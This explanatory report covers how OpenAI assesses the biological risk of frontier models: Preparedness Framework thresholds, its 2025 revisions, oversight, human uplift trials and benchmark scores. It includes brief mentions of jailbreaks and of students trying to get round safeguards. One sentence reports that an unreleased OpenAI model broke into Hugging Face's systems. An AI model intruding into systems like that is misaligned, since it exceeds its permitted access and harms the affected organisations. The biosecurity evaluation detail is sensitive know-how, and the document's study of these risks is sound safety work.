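# How OpenAI assesses the biological risk of its frontier models

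## How the Preparedness Framework leaves the decision to OpenAI

OpenAI checks its most capable AI models before release for abilities that could contribute to mass casualties. Biology is one of its main concerns, because a model that can guide a student through laboratory work might also help someone make a weapon. The rules for these checks are in the Preparedness Framework, a policy OpenAI published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025. Under this policy, OpenAI chooses the tests, rates the model, selects the safeguards and judges whether they are good enough. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a release, and OpenAI's board can reverse it.

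### What counts as dangerous

The assessment depends on uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A model that only repeats a textbook gives almost no uplift, because people can already read the textbook. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) outlined a way to measure uplift. Undergraduates with some biology coursework would write instructions for developing a known biological agent, either with a search engine alone or with a search engine and a GPT model, and OpenAI would compare the results for accuracy, completeness and innovation. The company ran a similar study in January 2024.

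OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels for biology. A model has High capability if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which leaves out most of the public. "Counterfactual" refers to uplift, the improvement over what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

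A model has Critical capability if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". OpenAI's standard for "highly dangerous" is a new agent comparable to those in Class A, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's category for pathogens that spread easily and kill many of the people they infect. A model also has Critical capability if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat "without human intervention".

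The definition of High uses a 2021 baseline, which includes search engines but not chatbots like ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. If OpenAI compared each model with its predecessor instead, a series of small improvements might never add up to a High rating, and a dangerous release by a competitor would make OpenAI's own model look less significant. A fixed date avoids both problems, but it makes experiments more awkward every year because researchers have to take away tools that participants now use routinely.

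Both levels refer to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company deals with smaller harms under other policies. At High, it expects more frequent attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups using known agents. At Critical, it considers millions of deaths possible. OpenAI also uses biological tests in place of chemical ones when it rates a model, because it thinks biological weapons could do more damage.

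### From test scores to a release

Before OpenAI puts a new frontier model into ChatGPT, its staff first run scalable evaluations, which are automated tests used as proxies for dangerous abilities. The biological tests include questions about sensitive steps in making a weapon and about fixing laboratory problems. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance at which the model may have reached High or Critical. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, because refusals would conceal the model's abilities, and uses the strongest settings and supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw out the same ability.

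Staff then compile the scores, with any observations that affect how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of leaders from across OpenAI. The company's leadership appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a deep dive, which draws on evidence that takes longer to gather, such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluation.

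OpenAI calls the determination a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how far to trust the tests, so a score alone does not settle the rating. OpenAI can also use this discretion to be cautious. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT Agent as High without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

If the model is High, the SAG needs a Safeguards Report before it can recommend release. For each plausible route to severe harm, the report has to identify the safeguards that block it, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. OpenAI can argue that its safeguards against malicious users work because the model refuses dangerous requests and withstands jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safeguards), because monitoring will catch misuse in time, or because only trusted people have access. High models also require security controls against theft. The SAG then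 recommends deployment, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them inadequate and proposes changes.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends its recommendation to the chief executive or the designated decision-maker, who can reject it. Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, so the SAG cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster". The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees leadership's decisions. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee and the full board can delay a launch until they are satisfied.

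Everyone in this chain judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the monitoring site AI Lab Watch, objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the passages on safeguards give no level of assurance, and concluded that the policy "isn't much of a commitment". The wording largely supports his view. OpenAI commits to setting an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but it picks the threshold case by case, and it presents its long table of possible safeguards only as illustrations. Two careful people could read the same Safeguards Report and disagree about release while both following the policy.

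### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that the limitations of its models had until then made them safe to deploy in the tracked areas. It revised the text partly because it expected to have models soon that could pose a severe risk, so it needed reliable safeguards and more planning across the company. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without major new training runs, so it needed automated tests that could keep pace.

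The revision halved the number of risk levels and changed the boundaries between them. The 2023 levels also covered nuclear and radiological threats, which OpenAI has since moved to a list of areas for further research.

| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | No such level |
| Medium | Meaningfully better help for existing experts in creating a known threat | No such level |
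| High | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or helps people with basic training create a known type of threat | Helps novices create a known threat |
| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, helps anyone at all create a known one, or completes the work without human intervention | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the work without human intervention |

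OpenAI explained that it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had no operational role. That is a fair reason for dropping those two, since neither blocked a release under the 2023 framework, but the changes to High and Critical matter more. In 2023, a model that helped an expert devise a new but fairly weak pathogen was rated High. Under the 2025 wording, such help is no longer enough on its own for a High rating, although OpenAI had earlier described a weak novel threat as a leading indicator of catastrophic ones. Help that would let a complete layperson make a known weapon has moved from Critical to High.

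The rule on release also changed, though by less than some of the coverage implied. Fortune (2025) contrasted the old promise to release nothing above "medium risk" with a new willingness to release high-risk models that have suitable protections. But the 2023 limit applied to a model's score after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a model that scored High without them, provided they brought it down to Medium. OpenAI was to check this by repeating the same capability tests on the protected model. It now calls that method flawed and assesses each safeguard separately. The criticism is sound, because a model that refuses every test question scores low even if a simple jailbreak would elicit the answers. The drawback is that release now depends on a judgment about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, rather than on a score.

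The rules on outside scrutiny weakened more. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations and safeguards. This left OpenAI some leeway, as the SAG could set how often audits took place and the worked examples assumed that OpenAI could find suitable auditors. The 2025 text has no general audit requirement for capability tests or misuse safeguards. If OpenAI decides that a model warrants deeper testing, it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". A similar condition covers outside attempts to break the safeguards, and the SAG "may opt" to consult independent experts. OpenAI does use outside testers, and it signed agreements with the American and British AI safety institutes in 2024, but under this wording it could release a High model that no outsider had examined.

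Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but objected to its weaker commitment to testing fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and it can reveal abilities that ordinary prompting misses. In 2023 OpenAI committed to testing "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place. The 2025 text gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do "if the weights will be released", meaning outsiders will be able to download and retrain the model. OpenAI's published list of changes does not mention this change.

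Adler is right about the wording. It makes sense for someone who uses a model only through ChatGPT, because they cannot retrain it and OpenAI wants its tests to match the access an attacker would have. If the company starts offering fine-tuning for an existing model, that can also trigger a new assessment. The reasoning is weaker if a thief obtains the weights, a case the policy leaves to its security controls. OpenAI still tests without refusals, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes outside testers working with a "railfree" variant that had no biological safeguards. However, OpenAI had promised to test models given extra training in the dangerous subject, which is different from removing their safeguards.

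The board kept its power to reverse a decision, but the 2025 text guarantees it less information. Under the 2023 text, the board was to receive a monthly risk report and the relevant documents automatically, and leadership was to consult it on appointments to the SAG. The 2025 text omits these provisions and says that the Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports. OpenAI also dropped the explicit trigger for new tests whenever effective computing power more than doubled, and gave lower priority to yearly safety drills in favour of continuous red-teaming.

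For models that reach the Critical level, both versions restrict development as well as release. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI would continue developing such a model only if safeguards reduced the risk to High, except for work that improved safety. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The document contains no such standard, so OpenAI also decides when the halt ends, although the 2025 rule reads as firmer than the 2023 one.

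### If a rival releases a dangerous model first

A clause added in 2025 lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the world would already be more dangerous, so strict rules at one company would do less to reduce the total risk.

To use the clause, OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that the situation has arisen, judge that adjusting its own requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It also has to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

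These are real limits, and the public acknowledgement would at least give critics something to check. But the minimum level of safeguards depends on the competitor's. If the competitor has almost none, OpenAI's safeguards could be stronger and still be weak, and the decision would then depend entirely on OpenAI's own estimate of the added risk. Competitors have a smaller influence even without the clause, because the SAG considers other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. Their models can therefore affect the decision about safeguards, even though the 2021 baseline excludes them from the capability rating.

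### How much the text binds OpenAI

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) criticised the policy's wording in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance theory, which examines what an object lets people do, to sort the policy's clauses by strength, from those that allow an action to those that demand it. They found that OpenAI requests evaluation of a few risks but demands it for none, encourages the release of models with Medium capability, and allows its chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

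Parts of this argument go further than the framework's text supports. OpenAI writes that every covered model "undergoes" the automated tests and that High models "must have" adequate safeguards before deployment, which is ordinary mandatory language. Coggins and colleagues discount it because the policy is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but that is an argument against relying on any voluntary company policy, however strictly worded. Deleting the Medium level leaves OpenAI free under this policy to release, without any biological safeguard, a model that substantially helps experts make known weapons, but it does not amount to encouraging such a release.

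Their account of oversight contains an error. They wrote that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-led the board's safety committee, relying on a May 2024 announcement in which OpenAI (2024) named him as one of its leaders. That September, OpenAI made the committee independent and removed Altman, leaving Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, in charge with three other directors. According to Fortune (2025), the four-person panel has the authority to halt a release it finds unsafe.

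The criticism of how the framework divides power still holds. Leadership appoints the advisers, funds their work, and can overrule or bypass them. Directors may step in, but the framework does not require their approval before a launch. Coggins and colleagues also recall that the board tried to hold Altman to account in 2023 and failed. Almost all of these powers were already in the 2023 text, as was the remark about the filibuster. The revision is therefore not to blame for them, but it did reduce the number of fixed checks on leadership's discretion.

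### The framework in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It repeats the High and Critical definitions for biology almost word for word as Tiers 2 and 3. It also covers much smaller harms than the Preparedness Framework, starting above 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It changes little on the points in dispute. OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, and the details of who decides on deployment are still only in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) said that the older policy "remains the foundation" of its approach.

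OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the company's announcement on August 18. It came after an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after early evidence that another model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. The day before, Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) had covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The 2023 framework made that team responsible for running the evaluations and writing the monthly reports, but the 2025 version assigns it no role by name.

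Astra also showed how OpenAI handles a Critical rating, though in cybersecurity rather than biology. The company paused one kind of training for about two weeks, Axios reported, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level, and described the stronger safeguards it would require. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, with the April 2025 text still in force, and appears not to have published a new version by early December.

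## Experiments with human participants

Experiments that measure uplift in people provide the most direct evidence on whether a model has reached High. OpenAI has run several such experiments with written questions since January 2024. Experiments in a physical laboratory come closer to the real concern, but they take months, and researchers have published very few.

### The January 2024 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 100 people. Half were biology experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4. The students used the ordinary GPT-4, while the experts used a research-only version that would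 answer dangerous questions. The experts worked under supervision at a secure site.

Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each task covered a different process and agent, so nobody could combine the answers into a plan for one weapon. Participants had five hours and typically needed about three. An outside expert, who did not know which participants had used GPT-4, scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the detail needed to carry them out) and innovation. A second expert and an automated grader checked the scores. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

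With GPT-4, experts scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, while students scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. GPT-4 did not save either group time or make the tasks seem easier, and innovation scores were low throughout. OpenAI suspected that completeness rose partly because language models produce long, detailed answers, while people who search the web do not always write down everything they find.

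OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and said the result was not conclusive. The gains were small, and none was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. OpenAI also did not know how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous. As a rough guide, it counted the answers that scored at least 8 for accuracy. Participants with GPT-4 gave more of these answers on almost every task, but those differences were not significant either.

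The experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask, or because their version of GPT-4 did not refuse. The study cannot separate these explanations, and OpenAI noticed students spending time trying to get round the safeguards. In a later experiment, reported in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI randomly assigned both experts and novices to the internet, the ordinary GPT-4o or a research-only GPT-4o, which allows a comparison of the two versions among people with similar knowledge.

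### What 25 people per arm can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement. At the usual 5% significance level, such a test with 25 people per arm has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 0.71 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary). The study's text does not give the standard deviation. If it was 2 points on the ten-point scale, the study had 80% power to detect a gain of about 1.4 points, well above the 0.88 points OpenAI observed among experts.

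The Bonferroni correction made statistical significance even harder to reach. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons. Even if GPT-4 had made no difference, 50 tests at the 5% level would produce two or three false positives on average. The correction guards against this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.1%. For the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at that level, the true difference would have to be about 1.17 standard deviations, or 2.3 points.

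If GPT-4 really raised experts' scores by 0.88 points, a study of this size would detect the gain about 46% of the time without the correction and about 5% of the time with it, assuming the same spread. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 65 people per arm without the correction, or 160 with it. A non-significant result was therefore likely even if the benefit was real. OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects, and said it had kept the number of participants down partly to limit how many people learned dangerous information.

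### The dispute over the correction

OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should have run only that test and reported a significant result, because it had an obvious question from the start, whether a language model makes people more accurate. In his view, the Bonferroni correction is for researchers who run many unrelated tests without a clear hypothesis and then report whichever one succeeds.

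Marcus also pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it, which would happen only once in 32 times if each task were a fair coin toss. On formulation, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, against one of the 25 without it, a fourfold difference that he considered alarming. But with only five successes in total, a split at least this uneven in GPT-4's favour would occur by chance about 17% of the time if GPT-4 made no difference.

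There is a reasonable case for the correction, because OpenAI examined many outcomes and did not say in its write-up that it had chosen one in advance as the most important. The 2023 framework did not prioritize accuracy either. If researchers choose total accuracy after seeing that it passes, the risk of a false positive is higher than 5%. The coin-toss argument is also weaker than it looks, because the same people did all five tasks. If a few stronger biologists happened to be assigned to the GPT-4 arm, they would have raised all five scores.

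Still, Marcus is right that the correction was too severe for the main question. Dividing the significance threshold by 50 is especially strict when outcomes overlap, as accuracy and completeness scores for the same answer are likely to do. OpenAI wrote that in this field missing a real danger may do much more harm than a false alarm, which is a reason to avoid a test that misses so many real effects. The study is best read as tentative evidence that an unrestricted GPT-4 helped experts, and much weaker evidence that the ordinary version helped students.

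Matthew Walsh (2024) noted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone with nearly all the right information could score about as low as someone with none. This scoring makes sense if it is meant to reflect whether a plan would work, but it can hide partial help from the model. Walsh also warned that people will suspect a conflict of interest when AI companies fund studies of their own products. Independent researchers, however, may not get access to unreleased or unrestricted models.

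### The ChatGPT Agent trial

OpenAI planned its next detailed novice trial around a specific effect size. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI first tried the method on experienced red-teamers without a biosafety background, then recruited contractors from science and engineering fields other than biology. Participants spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. Each then took two one-hour quizzes about producing a biological agent, one with search engines and other ordinary resources, and one with ChatGPT Agent.

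| Quiz | Average score without ChatGPT Agent | Average score with ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin, a plant toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI tested whether the agent improved scores by more than 0.6 standard deviations, which it called a large effect, and reported p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. The results gave no sign of an improvement that large, but they don't rule out a smaller one. The 95% confidence intervals in the card imply that the agent's effect on the average score was between a loss of 3 percentage points and a gain of 15 for abrin, and between a loss of 13 points and a gain of 11 for anthrax. Later in the card, OpenAI wrote that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift", which is a stronger claim than its test supports.

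The participants also used a version of the product with safeguards, which may have hidden some of the model's ability. The trial is therefore useful for judging whether the product is safe to release, but it cannot establish whether the underlying model has High capability. These novices had only an hour, whereas OpenAI wrote in the same card that a real attacker would need to question the model persistently over weeks or months.

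### What written tasks leave out

Someone can describe a laboratory technique correctly and still fail to carry it out. In the January 2024 study, OpenAI found that dangerous instructions were easier to find online than it had expected, and concluded that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise was more likely to hold attackers back. A written test cannot measure whether a model helps with practical work, such as recognising that cells look unhealthy or working out why an experiment has failed.

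In July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, to fill this gap. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) listed the same weaknesses in the earlier research, which had tested written work and used text alone. In the new study, experts and novices would do standard, harmless laboratory work that resembled more dangerous procedures, with help from GPT-4o. The model could respond to speech and images, so a novice could point a camera at unfamiliar equipment and ask what to do. According to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024), people with little skill in molecular biology would try to make *E. coli* bacteria produce insulin in the first experiment.

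In December 2025, Los Alamos researchers published results from a pilot of this kind in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). They recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used only the internet, and five also used ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT finished the three-day procedure, compared with one without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. Chemical analysis confirmed the right product for three people with ChatGPT and two without.

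These differences are far too small to show an effect with five people per group. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which made it easier for the internet group to finish. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) presents the findings more confidently, as showing ways AI can raise novices' skills. The pilot is more useful for its observations of how people worked. Volunteers found an early version with voice and video distracting and mostly relied on text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers switched to o1 with text, so the published comparison does not test the voice and vision features that OpenAI had emphasised.

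Los Alamos paid for the pilot, and OpenAI supplied the models and technical help. Three days after the paper's date, OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) described the partnership's evaluation work but gave no results. A search on 6 December 2026 found no published results for the experts OpenAI had planned to include.

### The 2026 laboratory trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest laboratory experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI tools, and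 77 to use the internet plus leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The OpenAI models included o3 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological content.

Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. Three of the five tasks formed the core of a procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used harmless materials and kept the steps separate. The main measure was how many participants completed all three of these tasks. Staff assessed the work without knowing which group each sample came from. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

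| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (measuring small volumes) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core tasks, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.759). Hong and colleagues had chosen the sample size expecting success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. In an analysis added after the trial, they combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps of most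 tasks. The results therefore fit anything from a slight disadvantage to a substantial benefit, but make a very large benefit unlikely.

The clearest gain was in cell culture. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded, against 63% of the internet group (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four secondary outcomes, because each task tested a separate skill and they thought a correction would be too strict. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125, so this result would not have been significant. The trial was more careful than OpenAI's 2024 study in that the researchers registered their main outcome in advance.

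OpenAI had some links to the trial but did not run it. The funders were Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI co-founded. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Hong and colleagues thanked staff at OpenAI and several other AI companies for help with design and operations. Advance registration and blind assessment limit how far these links could have shaped the result.

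### How far the results apply to newer models

The trial addresses the question behind a High rating more directly than OpenAI's own experiments do. Its participants had some technical education, its comparison group had no AI tools (much like the framework's 2021 baseline), and it tested practical work. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not dramatically increase what an average novice could do in eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about an unusually determined person, who could work for longer and might succeed where the average participant failed.

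Models have improved a great deal since then. In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, which scored above all its human experts on written biology tests. Participants in the 2025 trial struggled with molecular cloning partly because the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) later reported that GPT-5 had devised changes that made a cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. That experiment tested the model's ability to improve a method, not a novice's ability to use one, but it is a reason to expect fewer such mistakes from newer models.

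However, higher scores on written tests do not guarantee a similar improvement in the laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an experiment in which models from the same period as the trial made 57 novices about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks, compared with a pooled laboratory estimate of 1.4 times. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows physical technique better than text does. If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, a more knowledgeable model may help novices only a little more. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with the models of late 2026, so it is unknown how much more they help.

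Newer experiments can still be too small to show whether a model gives novices material uplift. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from one of two models: Beam, which is not made by OpenAI, or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The report acknowledged a small sample, an outlier and a lack of statistical significance, yet concluded that neither model offered material uplift. A small trial can miss a real difference, and comparing two AI models does not measure how much either adds to ordinary internet tools.

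A laboratory trial for every release would be impractical because models change faster than researchers can recruit participants and analyse results. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggested running a few large human experiments to find out where AI helps people, then building automated tests of those points for later models.

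## Model tests and expert judgment behind the "High" rating

OpenAI rates most new models without a new human trial. Its staff give the model written questions about laboratory work and compare its scores with those of scientists who took the same tests. For some releases, outside experts also use the model and judge how much it could help an attacker. The Safety Advisory Group weighs these results, but OpenAI has not published a formula for turning them into a rating.

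### The tests for High

OpenAI thinks a novice's main obstacle is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists pick up through experience and seldom write down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from four tests of this skill.

For ProtocolQA Open-Ended, OpenAI adapted 108 multiple-choice questions from FutureHouse, a research organisation. Each question presents a published procedure with a serious error, describes the failed result and asks for a fix. TroubleshootingBench applies the same idea to procedures that are not online. Scientists with doctorates documented 52 procedures they had used, changed several steps of any that came from a publication, and wrote three questions about each. This makes it hard for a model to pass by remembering a source.

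The virology test has 322 questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The model has to pick every true statement about a laboratory problem and no false ones. The tacit knowledge test has 60 multiple-choice questions, which OpenAI prepared with Gryphon Scientific. The questions cover details that people normally learn only by doing the work or knowing someone who does it.

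| Test | Source of the indicative threshold | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | About the 80th percentile of 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

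OpenAI counted three of the four as passes and treated Astra as High. It is considering retiring the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, because models may now score too close to the ceiling for either to show further progress.

The 2025 framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, but Astra refused many of these questions. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raises its scores. If the refused questions are left out instead, Astra scores about 86% for tacit knowledge, 60% for virology, 57% on TroubleshootingBench and 43% on ProtocolQA, and stays on the same side of all four thresholds.

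The thresholds are less reliable than they look. With 12 scientists, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of the best two or three. In July 2025, OpenAI described 54% on ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus score, but it now calls the same figure the 80th percentile. For tacit knowledge, it uses the consensus score of 80%, though the 80th-percentile expert scored 63%. Every model in the July 2025 comparison beat 63% and none beat 80%, so the choice of baseline determined whether they passed.

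OpenAI also tests biorisk knowledge more directly. In the July 2025 version, models wrote long answers about sensitive information at the five stages of creating a threat, and OpenAI's o1-preview graded the answers against a rubric that OpenAI had refined with a biosecurity expert. ChatGPT Agent and o3, both with web access, scored above 20% at every stage. OpenAI concluded that such models seemed able to bring together information across the whole process, but scoring above 20% is weak evidence for that. OpenAI was still testing biorisk knowledge in October 2026, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research.

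In August 2026, OpenAI said it ran capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to find an upper bound. The Astra card more accurately calls the results a lower bound, as the framework does.

### What critics say the tests miss

OpenAI's early reports lacked some of the human scores needed to interpret its models' results. In 2024 the researcher Luca Righetti disputed OpenAI's conclusion that the results for o1-preview ruled out meaningful help to novices. The model did about as well as experts on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, and OpenAI had published no human score for the tacit knowledge test. OpenAI has since fixed the reporting, with expert scores for both protocols and tacit knowledge in the ChatGPT Agent card and a threshold for every High test in the Astra card. Righetti's larger point still stands, because a model that scores below an expert may be very useful to a novice.

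Epoch AI, a research group, questioned in a 2025 review whether AI companies' biorisk tests measure the real danger. Most test knowledge and reasoning, but making a weapon also takes physical work. TroubleshootingBench partly addresses this gap by drawing on unpublished practical experience. However, it gives the model a clear written account of what went wrong, while a novice may not notice the problem or may describe it badly.

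OpenAI acknowledged a similar gap in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026), writing that existing benchmarks may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work, with its failed experiments and unclear images. Its new BioBasicsBench tests how well models interpret raw data in 100 routine tasks. OpenAI introduced it as a measure of how well models can help scientists, not as a test for the High rating.

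### The ChatGPT Agent decision

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in June 2025 that the company expected some successors of o3 to be rated High (Fortune, 2025). A month later, ChatGPT Agent became the first OpenAI product to receive the rating.

The automated tests did not clearly show that ChatGPT Agent was dangerous. With its refusals removed, it had the best ProtocolQA score of the models compared, but OpenAI reported that this was below the median expert's score of 42%. It did no better than earlier models on the virology test. All of these models, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low, beat the human average of 40% on the version of that test then in use.

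Web access made the scores harder to interpret, because a model could find an answer online instead of solving the problem. OpenAI previously reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on ProtocolQA, just above the median expert's score. After OpenAI did more to exclude leaked answers, the score fell below the median.

The experts' assessments gave more cause for concern. Seven people with backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 and its answers to knowledge questions at roughly the level of a subject expert, though it was less reliable on tasks that required tools. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience, by cutting days of research to minutes.

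They were less worried about beginners, who would still need practical skill and judgment. The model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person. They thought the real threat was a persistent, resourceful novice. But these were predictions, and OpenAI's own novice trial had found no large improvement. SecureBio's testers found the agent better than o3 mainly at tasks that required finding and combining many sources.

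OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It chose High as a precaution because its previous models had been close to the threshold and this one was slightly better. OpenAI reasoned that several improvements that each look minor could together push a model over the threshold.

### The safeguards it triggered

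OpenAI designed the safeguards around two routes to severe harm: a novice making a known biological threat, and an expert making or modifying one. Outside specialists had raised the concern about experts, which goes beyond the 2025 definition of High.

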